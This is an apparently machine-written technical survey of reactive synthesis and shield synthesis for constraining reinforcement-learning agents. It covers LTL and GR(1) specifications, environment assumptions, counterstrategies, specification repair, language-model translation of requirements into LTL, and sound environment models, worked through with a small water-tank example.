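# Reactive Synthesis and Controller Games for Constraining Learned Agents

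## Background: learned agents, temporal rules and games against the environment

Reactive synthesis automatically constructs a controller from a specification, which states what the controller must and must not do. Reactive systems, such as hardware circuits, communication protocols and embedded controllers, run indefinitely, repeatedly reading an input and producing an output. An engineer writes the specification in a formal logic, and an algorithm either produces a controller that satisfies it whatever inputs arrive or reports that no such controller exists.

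Since 2017 researchers have also applied these algorithms to learned agents. A learned agent is a system, usually a neural network, that has learned from experience how to choose actions. It is hard to prove anything about such a system, but synthesis can produce a shield, which is a program that blocks or replaces any of the agent's actions that could lead to a violation. The proof is about the shield, so it doesn't require understanding how the network works.

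### A water tank

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explained the idea with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. A much smaller tank has the same structure and is easy to work through by hand. Its level is a whole number. Levels 1 to 5 are safe, 0 means that the tank is empty, and 6 or more means that it overflows. The controller decides one thing only, the position of the inflow valve. At each step it sees the level and sets the valve, and then the level changes:

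- with the valve open, the level rises by 0, 1 or 2;
- with the valve closed, the level stays the same or falls by 1.

The environment, meaning everything the controller does not control, picks the amount. Here it consists of the water pressure and the people running hot taps. To limit wear, the valve must also keep its new position for one more step after a switch. Opening the valve therefore commits the controller to two steps of inflow, and closing it commits the controller to two steps without inflow.

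In the original example, a heater keeps the water warm, and nobody knows beforehand how its energy use depends on the water level. An engineer can write down the limits on the level and the rule about the valve in advance, but a learning agent is needed to find out by trial and error how to keep energy use low.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that deals with this kind of trying. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and chooses an action; the environment moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. A rule that maps what the agent observes to an action is a policy. In deep reinforcement learning a neural network represents the policy, as in the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Training looks for a policy with the highest expected return, where the return adds up all the rewards r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, with later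 ones usually counting for less:

R = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, fixes how much less.

The standard model of the environment is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has a set of states, one of which is the initial state, a set of actions, a transition function that gives the probability of each next state for every state and action, and a reward for each transition. If the three possible rises in the tank are equally likely, opening the valve at level 2 leads to level 2, 3 or 4 with probability 1/3 each. These probabilities may depend only on the current state and action, so a state of the tank has to record the level, the valve's position and whether the valve has just switched. The agent normally starts without knowing the probabilities, so it has to balance exploring, which means taking actions whose consequences it cannot yet predict, against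 exploiting the best action it has found so far.

Subtracting something from the reward whenever such an agent does harm can make it safer but doesn't guarantee safety, for reasons that have little to do with how well the training works. During exploration, an agent that learns from penalties alone has to cause an overflow to learn that overflowing is bad. The policy with the highest return may also still cause harm, because the return adds penalties and other rewards together. Suppose that a risky valve setting earns 1 point more than the careful one each time the agent uses it, and causes an overflow once in 200 times. A penalty of 100 subtracts only half a point per use on average, so the policy with the highest return takes the risk. A penalty of 1,000 would reverse the choice, but to set it correctly the designer must already know roughly how likely an overflow is.

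The review article *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, in *Communications of the ACM*, describes a simulated drone that had to deliver a package among buildings, with a 5% chance at each step that the wind would push it off course. Although the reward included a penalty for crashes, the drone trained without a shield learned to fly the shortest and narrowest route, at a relatively high risk of hitting a building. Penalties don't guarantee a safe policy even when a shield prevents harm during training. Alshiekh and colleagues considered penalizing the agent each time the shield overrides it, and pointed out that the final policy may still include unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training ends.

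*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* divides research on safe reinforcement learning into three groups. The first shapes the reward to favour safe behaviour, and the second adds a constraint as a second cost function. Both change what training optimizes. The third blocks unsafe actions while the system runs, both in training and in use, and reactive synthesis is one way to compute which actions to block. This approach requires a model of the environment, at least of the parts that matter for safety, because without one nobody can tell that an action is dangerous before it is tried.

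### Rules about sequences

"Never overflow" and the rule about the valve are both statements about an entire run of the tank. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a language for such statements. Its formulas are built from yes-or-no facts about a single step, such as "the valve is open", using "and", "or", "not" and operators that refer to other steps of an infinite sequence. Four of these operators are used most often.

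| Operator | Symbol | True at a given step if | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| always | G | the statement holds at that step and at all later ones | Two crossing roads never both have a green light. |
| eventually | F | the statement holds at that step or at some later one | The parcel arrives. |
| next | X | the statement holds one step later | The lift doors are closing now, and at the next step they are shut. |
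| until | U | the second statement holds at that step or some later one, and the first holds at every step before then | The phone rings until someone answers. |

The definition of "until" is stricter than everyday usage. "The phone rings until somebody answers" requires that somebody eventually answers, so a phone that rings for ever violates it. *Synthesis of Reactive(1) Designs* (Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues, 2011) defines two of the other operators as abbreviations. "Eventually p" is short for "true until p", and "always p" means that "not p" never occurs. Operators can be nested, and their order matters. "Always eventually p" means that p keeps recurring for ever, while "eventually always p" means that p holds permanently from some point on.

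Computer scientists divide the resulting properties into safety and liveness, a distinction Leslie Lamport drew in 1977. A safety property says that something bad never happens, and a liveness property says that something good eventually happens. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gave a formal definition of liveness alongside one of safety. A property is a safety property if every sequence that violates it has a finite beginning after which no continuation can satisfy the property. It is a liveness property if every finite beginning has some continuation that satisfies it. Never overflowing is therefore a safety property, because nothing that happens later can undo an overflow, while eventually delivering a parcel is a liveness property, because a late parcel can still arrive.

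Many useful properties are neither safety nor liveness properties. "Until" is the standard example, since the ringing must not stop before someone answers (safety) and someone must answer (liveness). Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. For a property P, let S be the set of sequences in which no finite beginning rules P out, and let L contain all the sequences in P together with all those outside S. S is a safety property, and the sequences in both S and L are exactly those in P. L is a liveness property because every finite beginning has a continuation in L. If the beginning can still be continued to a sequence in P, that sequence is in L. If not, all its continuations are outside S and therefore in L.

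The difference between safety and liveness matters to a program that watches a system as it runs. A run breaks a safety property at an identifiable moment, and the program can try to act before then. A liveness property has no such moment, so whenever the program steps in to force the good thing, it may be acting too early. "The tank eventually fills to level 5" is a liveness property, but adding a deadline, as in "the tank fills to level 5 within 30 steps", makes it a safety property, because after 30 steps it is clear whether it has failed. The tank's own rules, on the level and on the valve, are all safety properties.

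### Why a game

A specification says which sequences are acceptable, but the controller only sets the valve, and the environment determines the rest of the sequence. It is therefore not enough that some sequence satisfies the rules. Suppose the tank is at level 2 with the valve closed and free to switch. If the controller opens the valve, the level might rise by 1 in each of the next two steps, and the controller could then close the valve at level 4 with no rule broken. But the level might instead rise by 2 in each step, and the tank would overflow. After the first rise of 2, the controller can tell that an overflow is possible but can't prevent it, because the valve has to stay open for another step. The mistake was opening the valve, two steps before the overflow. Alshiekh and colleagues make the same point with a car driving towards a cliff, which has to brake long before it reaches the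 edge.

The controller needs a response to everything the environment may do, which means it needs a winning strategy in a game. The construction removes the probabilities from the MDP and lets a second player, the environment, choose among the outcomes that used to be random. *Games on Graphs* (Bertrand, Bouyer-Decitre and colleagues, 2023) defines a strategy as a full description of a player's moves in all situations. A strategy is winning if the player who follows it wins every possible play, and the states from which the controller has a winning strategy form its winning region. The game treats the environment as an opponent to cover every possible outcome, not because the environment is thought to be hostile.

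The controller should therefore leave the valve closed at level 2. The level may fall to 1, and opening is safe from there because two rises of 2 bring it to exactly 5. If the valve had to keep its new position for two more steps instead of one, opening it could add 6, which would overflow the tank even from level 1, while keeping it closed forever might let the tank run dry. No controller could then satisfy the rules against every behaviour of the environment, so the specification would not be realizable, even though many individual sequences would satisfy it.

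Planning for the worst case can be too pessimistic, because it ignores how likely each outcome is. If all rises are equally likely, opening the valve at level 2 causes an overflow within the two steps only one time in nine, but the game treats this the same as a certain overflow, and would do so even if the chance were one in a billion. Sometimes the worst case leaves the controller with no safe action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that shares the air with others and cannot rule out a collision if they may fly in any way. Some shields handle such cases by using the probabilities and tolerating a small risk. The advantage of a worst-case guarantee is that it depends only on the list of possible outcomes being complete, so it holds even if the probabilities were estimated incorrectly.

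### From Church's circuits to shields

In 1957, at a summer institute at Cornell University, the logician Alonzo Church posed the problem of finding a circuit that satisfies a given requirement, expressed in a suitable logic, or determining that there is none. *Optimizing Winning Strategies in Regular Infinite Games* (Thomas, 2008) reproduces his wording. The talk appeared in print as *Applications of recursive arithmetic to the problem of circuit synthesis* (1960). Church lectured again on logic and automata at the International Congress of Mathematicians in 1962, in *Logic, arithmetic, and automata* (1963).

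The difficulty is that a circuit must respond to each input as it arrives. In an example from Thomas, the output must be 1 at every step if the input ever contains a 1, and 0 at every step otherwise. Every complete input sequence has a correct output sequence, but no circuit can always produce it, because the first output can depend on inputs that arrive arbitrarily late.

J. Richard Büchi and Lawrence Landweber solved the problem in *Solving Sequential Conditions by Finite State Strategies* (1967; journal version 1969), which gives an algorithm that decides whether a finite machine can meet the requirement and constructs one if so. They stated the problem as a game between the system and the environment, an idea that Finkbeiner, in *Synthesis of Reactive Systems*, traces to Robert McNaughton. They proved that one of the two players always has a winning strategy that needs only finite memory.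 So when no controller exists, the environment has a strategy that defeats every controller, and an engineer can study that strategy to see what is wrong with the specification.

Büchi and Landweber's method was impractical because their logic for writing requirements is so expressive that the time needed to handle it outgrows any fixed tower of exponentials. LTL, which Amir Pnueli introduced into computer science in 1977, was more promising. The first two methods for synthesizing programs from temporal logic checked only whether some sequence satisfied the formula. As Bloem, Jobstmann and colleagues remark, this overlooked that the environment is an adversary. *On the Synthesis of a Reactive Module* (Pnueli and Rosner, 1989) again treated the environment as an adversary. Its method takes time doubly exponential in the length of the formula, which was a great improvement but still enough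 to discourage most practitioners.

Shields were a response to this discouragement. In *Shield Synthesis*, Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues (2015) considered hardware designs that are too complex to verify and whose complete specification may be as hard to write as the design itself. Their example is a traffic-light controller with sensors, pedestrian buttons and elaborate optimization, for which only a few rules are essential: the two roads never have green at the same time, both have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green never passes from one road to the other without a moment of red for both. They proposed leaving the controller unchanged and synthesizing a small component to enforce those rules, which corrects the controller's output only when necessary and as little as possible. Earlier enforcement methods halted the offending program or delayed its actions until they had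 been proved harmless, neither of which is acceptable for a traffic light.

A neural network is another design that is too complex to verify, and Alshiekh and colleagues applied the idea to reinforcement learning two years later. Nathan Fulton and André Platzer independently developed a related method, published in 2018, that uses a theorem prover instead of a game. The weak point is still the model of the environment. In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) observe that shields typically require the safety-relevant transition probabilities to be known, and users seldom know them. Their own shields use a set of possible probabilities for each transition and guarantee safety with a chosen probability, even in the worst case the set allows.

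## Writing the rules and the assumptions about the environment

A synthesis algorithm cannot work from English, so an engineer has to write the tank's rules in LTL. The first step is to choose the yes-or-no facts that the formulas may mention. For the tank these are comparisons of the level with a number, such as "level ≥ 1", and the position of the valve, open or closed. With ∧ for "and" and → for "if … then", the rules are:

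1. G (level ≥ 1 ∧ level ≤ 5)
2. G ((closed ∧ X open) → X X open)
3. G ((open ∧ X closed) → X X closed)

Formula 2 means that whenever the valve is closed at one step and open at the next, it is also open at the step after that. Formula 3 is the same rule with "open" and "closed" swapped.

An "if … then" formula is false only when its first half is true and its second half is false, so formula 2 has no effect at steps where the valve is not about to open. The brackets also matter. The similar formula "G (closed ∧ X open) → X X open" has the condition that at every step the valve is closed and is open one step later. No sequence meets that condition, so the formula is true of every sequence and forbids nothing.

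Alechina and Logan, in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Shields*, write the rules of the original 100-litre tank in the same way. There the valve has to hold its position for three seconds, which takes one more X. They also explain that a formula is a safety property if its only temporal operators are X and G and it applies "not" only to single facts. The tank's formulas pass this test once "if p then q" is rewritten as "not p, or q".

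Here are two runs of the tank.

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, level | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Run A, valve | closed | open | open | closed | closed | closed |
| Run B, level | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Run B, valve | closed | open | closed | closed | closed | closed |

Run A then returns to level 2 with the valve closed and repeats forever. Its level stays between 1 and 5. The condition of formula 2 is true at step 0, and the valve is open at step 2. The condition of formula 3 is true at step 2, and the valve is closed at step 4. So run A satisfies all three formulas. Run B also keeps to the permitted levels, but starting at step 0 its valve is closed, then open, then closed again. Formula 2 therefore fails at step 0, and one failure makes a G formula false for the whole run.

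### Assumptions and guarantees

No controller can satisfy these formulas on their own, because nothing in them limits how fast the water comes in. The engineer has to add the limits on how much the level can change in one step, with the valve open and with it closed. The specification then has the form

assumptions → guarantees

and a controller is correct if it meets the guarantees in every run in which the environment meets the assumptions. This is the assume-guarantee form.

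It has a weakness, because an "if … then" statement is also true whenever its first half is false. Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014), in *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, compare it to a football coach who promises the owners a win provided that no player gets injured. The coach can keep the promise by injuring a player. Their formal example has a request signal r and a grant signal g:

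(G F r ∧ G (r → X (¬r W g))) → G (r → X g)

W is the "weak until" operator, which does not require its second operand ever to become true. The formula assumes that the environment keeps making requests for ever but never repeats one before a grant. If this assumption holds, the controller must grant every request at the next step. A controller that never grants anything also satisfies the formula, because the environment may not make a second request without a grant, so it cannot keep requesting for ever and the assumption is false.

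Existing synthesis tools can produce controllers that meet their specification by preventing the environment from fulfilling its assumptions. In *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019) placed two robots in a six-cell maze whose upper and lower halves connect only through the middle. The controlled robot had to keep visiting two opposite corners, on the assumption that the other robot kept visiting the other two. The synthesis tool slugs returned a strategy in which the controlled robot waits until the other robot has moved to the upper half, then drives into one of that robot's corners and stays there forever. They solved this by also requiring that, at every moment, the environment can still fulfil its assumptions about what keeps recurring. Their algorithm has the same asymptotic complexity as the standard one. The requirement has to be built into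 the algorithm because it concerns what could still happen after each moment, while an LTL formula can only describe what does happen in a run.

A guarantee can also lapse because the real environment violates an assumption without the controller causing it. In another example from Bloem and colleagues, a flight control system has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 100 or more arrive, the formula is satisfied whatever the controller does next, so the synthesized program may stop serving planes altogether. A better algorithm can prevent a controller from causing its own assumptions to fail, but no algorithm can ensure that the real environment satisfies them.

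### When no controller exists

A specification is unrealizable if no controller can satisfy it. The environment then has a winning plan, called a counterstrategy, which many tools can return.

For example, if the tank's valve has to keep a new position for two more steps instead of one, the counterstrategy is to remove 1 unit whenever the valve is closed and add 2 whenever it is open. An engineer can see that this depends on three 2-unit rises in a row. She can shorten the waiting time or buy a larger tank. If the pipes cannot deliver water that fast, she can instead add the assumption that any three consecutive steps bring in at most 4 units. Opening the valve at level 1 then raises the level to 5 at most, and the specification becomes realizable.

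*Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) discusses a specification in which every request needs a grant, but a cancel signal forces the grant to stay off. The environment wins by always cancelling. Assuming that it never cancels makes the specification realizable, but a real environment will probably break that assumption soon. A weaker assumption is enough, namely that after each request the environment eventually stops cancelling unless a grant has already come.

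Reading a counterstrategy can be hard work. The engineers in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)* (2016) played the forklift's moves by hand against the synthesized environment to find out why they lost. The cause was often simple, such as an alternative they had forgotten to include in a safety rule. In one case they had to step through long chains of nearly identical states before the environment acknowledged the same lifting operation twice.

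*Counter-Strategy Guided Refinement of GR(1) Temporal Logic Specifications* (2013) automates the repair of unrealizable specifications. It computes a counterstrategy, generates candidate assumptions that exclude it, and adds one to the specification. If the result is still unrealizable, it repeats the process with a new counterstrategy. *Minimal Assumptions Refinement for GR(1) Specifications* (2019) describes the resulting tree of candidates, in which a branch ends when the specification becomes realizable or its assumptions contradict each other. The search finds assumptions that make synthesis succeed, but an engineer still has to check whether they are true of the actual pipes or forklift.

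### GR(1)

Synthesis from full LTL is slow, so many tools accept only a restricted class of specifications called GR(1), short for generalized reactivity of rank 1. A GR(1) specification has the form

(θₑ ∧ G ρₑ ∧ G F J₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Jₘ) → (θₛ ∧ G ρₛ ∧ G F K₁ ∧ … ∧ G F Kₙ)

The left side describes the environment and the right side the controller. Each side has the same three parts: a condition θ on the start, a rule ρ that relates each step to the next, and a list of conditions that must hold infinitely often. Solving the corresponding game takes time quadratic in the number of states.

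An engineer can work around the limits of this form by adding variables that remember the past. Formulas 2 and 3 refer to two steps ahead, which ρ cannot do. With a variable "switched" that is true whenever the valve has just changed position, they become the one-step rule that if switched is true, the valve stays where it is. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an office robot that must keep visiting two offices, never be in the conference room while it is busy, and visit the break room at least once. The office visits are recurring conditions, and the conference room needs a one-step rule. For the break room, the engineer adds a variable that becomes true at the first visit and stays true, and makes its being true a recurring condition.

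GR(1) cannot express some controller guarantees, such as "eventually always p". An engineer therefore cannot require that the valve stays closed from some point on, even by adding variables that only record the past. GR(1) also needs a finite number of discrete states, so the engineer has to divide continuous quantities such as speed into intervals.

GR(1) tools usually interpret the implication from assumptions to guarantees more strictly than ordinary logic does. The controller must obey its safety guarantees for at least as long as the environment obeys its safety assumptions. As Bloem and colleagues point out, this rules out the controller that never grants anything, because it breaks its guarantee before the environment breaks an assumption. But if the guarantee is only that each request *eventually* gets a grant, the controller that never grants anything wins again, because there is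 no moment at which it breaks the guarantee.

### Repairing the rules while the agent runs

None of this helps when an assumption fails during use. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, built a shield that can change its own specification. A monitor compares what the environment does with the written assumptions. At a violation the agent pauses and a repair program takes over:

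1. It weakens the assumptions until they allow what has just happened.
2. A synthesis tool checks whether the guarantees are still realizable.
3. If they are not, the tool returns a counterstrategy, and the program weakens the guarantees until a controller exists.
4. The tool computes a new shield, and the agent continues.

The weakening uses inductive logic programming, a form of machine learning that searches for logical rules consistent with given examples. It produces a list of changed formulas that an engineer can read.

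One test was Minepump, a standard synthesis problem about a pump in a mine. The pump must run after high water and must be off after methane, because running it then could cause an explosion. The original specification assumed that high water and methane never occur together. In the evaluation they did, so the two guarantees contradicted each other. The repaired specification requires pumping only when there is high water and no methane. Logic alone does not favour this repair over one that pumps despite the methane. It is right only because an explosion is worse than a flood, which a person has to judge.

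The other test was the Atari game Seaquest, in which a submarine rescues divers and must not run out of oxygen. The specification assumed that each step underwater uses one unit of oxygen. In the evaluation, this rate doubled once 48 units were left. The repair dropped that assumption and two of the goals about reaching divers, but kept the oxygen rule.

| Test | Agent | Average reward in evaluation | Episodes that obeyed the rules |
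|---|---|---|---|
| Minepump | learned, no shield | −672 | 0% |
| Minepump | learned, fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Minepump | learned, adaptive shield | −765 | 100% |
| Minepump | synthesized controller with the repaired rules, no learning | −1,018 | 100% |
| Seaquest | learned, no shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | learned, fixed shield | 0 | 0% |
| Seaquest | learned, adaptive shield | 59 | 100% |
| Seaquest | learned, shield repaired in advance | 76 | 100% |

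The fixed shields had worked perfectly in training, where the assumptions held. Two methods that build the constraint into training did no better in Minepump, where they obeyed the rules in about 1% of evaluation episodes. In Seaquest they always kept enough oxygen but earned only 20 to 22 points. The adaptive shield scored lower than the one repaired in advance, but the difference is within the noise of five training runs.

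The 100% figures cover only the repaired rules for Minepump and only the oxygen rule for Seaquest. In Seaquest, the shield blocks actions that would put the divers out of reach, but it does not make the agent go to them. The Seaquest test also left enough time for a repair. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so from the maximum depth of 92 it needs 23 steps to surface, which use 46 units of oxygen at the doubled rate. If the rate had doubled at 40 units instead of 48, a submarine at the bottom would have run out of oxygen before surfacing, and the program could have restored realizability only by weakening the oxygen rule.

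Three of the same researchers, Georgescu, Alrajeh and Uchitel, have since criticized the repair procedure in *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026). Their example is an arbiter that grants two devices access to a shared bus and must not grant access while the bus is locked. The original specification assumes that the bus is never locked. When this assumption was violated, the earlier procedure stopped at the first repair that worked, which deleted both the assumption and the rule against granting access to a locked bus. Weakening the assumption to say that the bus always becomes available again preserves every guarantee. The new method searches a larger set of repairs, and in all the case studies it found some that kept all the original guarantees. However, the weaker assumption is harder to monitor. A monitor can detect a violation of the original assumption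 as soon as the bus is locked, but no finite observation can prove that the bus will stay locked forever.

### From English to LTL

Software can generate some formulas from a model of the robot and its surroundings. *INPROVF* (2025), a system that repairs robot controllers with language models, gives the example that one object cannot be in two places at once. People who know what the system should do have to supply the rest, but few of them can write LTL. Researchers have therefore measured how well language models translate their descriptions into LTL.

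*Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* (2025) tested GPT-4o on 112 requirements from two real aerospace systems. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o translated 49 correctly. It translated "unless" as "not" instead of "until", and missed delays that the text only implied. In *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*, Newcomb and Ochoa (2026) gave 15 requirements to six newer models, five times each. The success rate on the first attempt ranged from 63% for GPT 5-mini to 83% for GPT 5.2. With five attempts, the models found at least one correct formula for 87% to 93% of the requirements, but someone has to recognize which one is correct. Stronger models have appeared since, so these percentages are probably too low for current models.

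Small models that run on a company's own computers do worse, though checks help. *LTLGuard* (Andresel, Mateis and colleagues, 2026) restricted the model's output to valid LTL, added similar solved examples to the prompt and sent error messages back to the model. On 70 requirements, this raised the accuracy of a 14-billion-parameter model from 69% to 79%, and that of a weaker one from 7% to 40%. On a harder set of 36 requirements, removing the solved examples that closely resembled the test questions reduced accuracy from 75% to 50%. Some of the remaining errors were reasonable readings of ambiguous English. For example, "Every request is followed by a grant" may mean that the grant comes in the same step, in the next step or at some later time.

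A consistency check catches other mistakes by testing whether any sequence satisfies all the formulas together. In one trial, Andresel and colleagues entered the rules "every request must be granted", "no request shall be granted" and "some request will be made". The language model mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests". The check found that this conflicted with the third, which pointed to the error. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) likewise combines a language model with a verification filter and a repair module.

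Checks of this kind find formulas that conflict, so they miss a formula that is merely too weak. In Newcomb and Ochoa's test, the models did worst, with 17% correct, on a requirement that allowed a manual override except under two named conditions. A typical translation was "always, if neither condition holds, the override is allowed at the next step". This formula does not forbid an override when one of the conditions holds, yet it is valid LTL, consistent, and easy for a controller to satisfy. Newcomb and Ochoa recommend inspecting every "if … then" by hand and using a tool that draws formulas as timelines. Someone who cannot read LTL can also write a few sequences that should break the rule, like run B of the tank, and have a program check that the formula rejects them.

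## Building a model of the environment that the guarantee can rest on

Besides formulas, a synthesis algorithm needs a model of what the environment can do. The algorithm works only on this model, so its proof applies to the real tank only if everything the real environment can do is also possible in the model.

Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*, state the condition for single transitions. Let P(s′ | s, a) be the real probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and let P′(s′ | s, a) be the probability in the model. If the specification only forbids certain states, the model is good enough when, for all s, a and s′,

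P(s′ | s, a) > 0 implies P′(s′ | s, a) > 0

A model is a sound abstraction if it includes every move the real environment can make. The shield allows an action only if the agent can still avoid a violation afterwards, whatever the modelled environment does. If the model is sound, the agent can therefore avoid a violation in the real environment too. Extra moves in the model make the shield stricter but not less safe.

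The model's states may also be coarser than the real ones. Alshiekh and colleagues use a function to label each real state, and they require the model to accept every sequence of labels and actions that can really occur. They also proved that the shield blocks an action only if that action would be dangerous in some environment that fits both the model and everything observed so far. An engineer who wants a more permissive shield with the same guarantee therefore needs a more precise model.

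If the agent must also reach a goal, extra transitions in the model are no longer harmless, and the guarantee of Carr and colleagues requires the model to have exactly the same transitions as the real environment. Otherwise, a robot could enter a dead end because the model contains an exit that the real corridor lacks.

### A missing inflow value

In the small tank, one missing number is enough to break the guarantee. Suppose the engineer measured the inflow only while the water pressure was low, and recorded rises of 0 and 1 but never 2. The shield computed from this model differs from the correct one:

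| Rises in the model | Shield allows opening the valve at | Shield allows keeping it open at |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 (correct) | level 1 | levels 1 to 3 |
| 0, 1 | levels 1 to 3 | levels 1 to 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | no shield exists | no shield exists |

With the second shield, an agent may open the valve at level 3. If the three real rises are equally likely, the tank then overflows within two steps in three of nine cases: a rise of 1 and then 2, 2 and then 1, or 2 twice. When the first rise is 2, the level reaches 5, which the model rules out, so the shield could in principle detect the mistake, but too late to close the valve. When the first rise is 1, there is no sign of the mistake until the tank overflows.

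In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller wins as soon as the environment does something the model rules out. The shield then allows every action, much as the flight controller may stop serving planes once 100 have arrived.

The last row of the table shows the opposite mistake, where the model includes a rise of 3 that never happens in practice. This makes the specification unrealizable, as a longer waiting time for the valve did. The engineer therefore has a good reason to keep the model small, but she must be sure that any behavior she removes is impossible.

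### What a model can leave out

A model can omit features that don't affect safety. For a delivery drone, *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* lists the temperature and the drone's destination as examples. For the tank, the engineer can leave out the heater, even though the agent is trying to reduce energy use. Omitting such features may make it feasible to compute a shield for an environment where computing the best policy is infeasible.

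The model can also leave out a feature that affects safety only through quantities the model already lets vary. For example, people may use more hot water in the morning, but the model can ignore the time of day as long as it allows the full day's range of outflows at every hour.

The same approach works for unpredictable behaviour if a limit on it is known. In *Shielded Reinforcement Learning Under Dynamic Temporal Logic Constraints*, Yüksel, Buyukkocak and Aksaray (2026) consider a robot that has to reach a moving charging station before a deadline. The robot knows the station's top speed but not its route. To determine when the robot must leave, their method adds the farthest the station could still travel to its current distance, and subtracts the strongest possible disturbance from the robot's top speed. If the robot can drive at 2 metres per second, wind can reduce that by 0.5, and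 the station is 60 metres away and moves at up to 0.5 metres per second, the robot must leave when 60 seconds remain. In that time the station can get 90 metres away, which is how far the robot travels at 1.5 metres per second. The calculation only works for a robot that can move in any direction without turning first.

### Dividing a continuous space into cells

Levels, speeds and positions are continuous, so the engineer often has to divide them into intervals. With several quantities, the intervals form cells, and each cell becomes a state of the game. *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems* (Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues, 2023) does this for systems that combine continuous motion with sudden changes. Its main example is a bouncing ball that loses a random part of its speed at each bounce. Every 0.1 seconds the agent decides whether to hit the ball, and a hit works only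 if the ball is at least 4 metres up. The ball must never come to rest, and the agent should use as few hits as possible.

The state consists of the ball's height and velocity, so the cells are small rectangles. One cell leads to another under an action if some point in the first can reach some point in the second. This makes the cells a sound abstraction, so a strategy that is safe for the cells is also safe for the ball.

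Computing which cells lead to which is difficult. For the ball, an exact answer is possible but can take doubly exponential time. For motion that involves trigonometric functions, the problem is undecidable, which means that no algorithm can solve every case. Brorholt and colleagues therefore placed a grid of sample points in each cell, simulated one time step from each point and recorded the cells where the simulations ended. This is much faster but can miss transitions, the same mistake as leaving out the rise of 2.

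They compared their method with JuliaReach, a tool that computes a set guaranteed to contain every reachable state. They tested the sampled shields with an agent that chose actions at random, because a trained agent might avoid unsafe actions without the shield's help.

| Method | Cells | Time | Result for the bouncing ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 sample points per cell | 0.9 million | 1 min 50 s | shield failed in testing |
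| 16 sample points per cell | 0.9 million | 2 min 14 s | no violation in a million episodes |
| 16 sample points per cell | 3.6 million | 19 min | no violation in a million episodes |
| JuliaReach, coarse time step | 3.6 million | 24 h 30 min | no shield, starting state counted as unsafe |
| JuliaReach, fine time step | 3.6 million | 41 h 5 min | shield with a proof of safety |

A million episodes without a violation is strong evidence, but it cannot rule out a failure rate of one in a million. The evidence also comes from the states that a random agent visits, and a trained agent may spend its time in different ones.

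Another of their experiments shows that such tests can miss gaps in the model. For a voltage converter divided into coarse cells, the sparsest sampling produced a shield in 41 seconds, and testing found no violation. With more sample points, the algorithm found transitions that the sparse sampling had missed and classified even the starting state as unsafe. The first shield existed only because its model was incomplete. With finer cells, the algorithm found a shield even with the denser sampling.

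*Uppaal Coshy* (2025) presents a later tool that automates the synthesis of shields for such systems and stores them compactly as decision trees.

### Reasoning about numbers directly

Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*, avoid cells by keeping the numbers in the specification. LTL modulo theories is an extension of LTL in which comparisons such as y ≤ x can take the place of yes-or-no facts. The "theory" fixes what kind of numbers the variables are and which operations the formulas may use. In their example, the environment chooses a whole number x at each step and the controller answers with a whole number y. Two rules apply at every step:

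- if x < 10, then y > 9 at the next step;
- if x ≥ 10, then y ≤ x at the same step.

The controller can satisfy both by always choosing 10. To find such strategies automatically, Rodríguez and colleagues translate the specification into ordinary LTL, a method called Boolean abstraction. It replaces the comparisons x < 10, y > 9 and y ≤ x with three yes-or-no variables. These variables are not independent. If x is 5, for example, no y satisfies both y > 9 and y ≤ x. The method therefore sorts the infinitely many values of x into groups, according to which combinations of answers they leave open to the controller. Here there are three groups:

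- If x is 10 or more, some y satisfies both comparisons.
- If x is 9, every y satisfies exactly one of them.
- If x is 8 or less, y can satisfy either one or neither, but not both.

In the translated game, the environment picks a group and the controller picks one of the open combinations. An existing LTL tool can solve this game, which has a winning strategy exactly when the original specification has one.

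Whether a specification is realizable can depend on whether its variables are whole numbers or real numbers. If the second rule required y < x, the environment could choose 5 and then 10, leaving the controller without a valid move because no whole number lies between 9 and 10. With real numbers, the controller could choose 9.5. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) studies how to tell the engineer why a specification is unrealizable.

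Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025), in *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use this logic to check in advance that a shield will always have a safe action available. Their robot crosses an unknown area using 23 lidar readings, each giving the distance to the nearest obstacle in one direction. At each step it chooses how far to turn and how far to drive. Some rules prevent collisions, for instance by forbidding a right turn if any reading is below a certain threshold. Another rule stops the robot from going in circles by forbidding it to repeat an action it recently took in the same place. Each rule is reasonable, but together they can forbid every action, for example when a robot in a tight corner has already tried every movement that the collision rules permit.

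The check treats the sensor readings and the shield's memory as the environment's moves, and the robot's action as the controller's move. One version of the shield, with a memory of the last 100 steps, found a safe action every time in 500 test episodes, but the check proved that this version would have no safe action in some situations.

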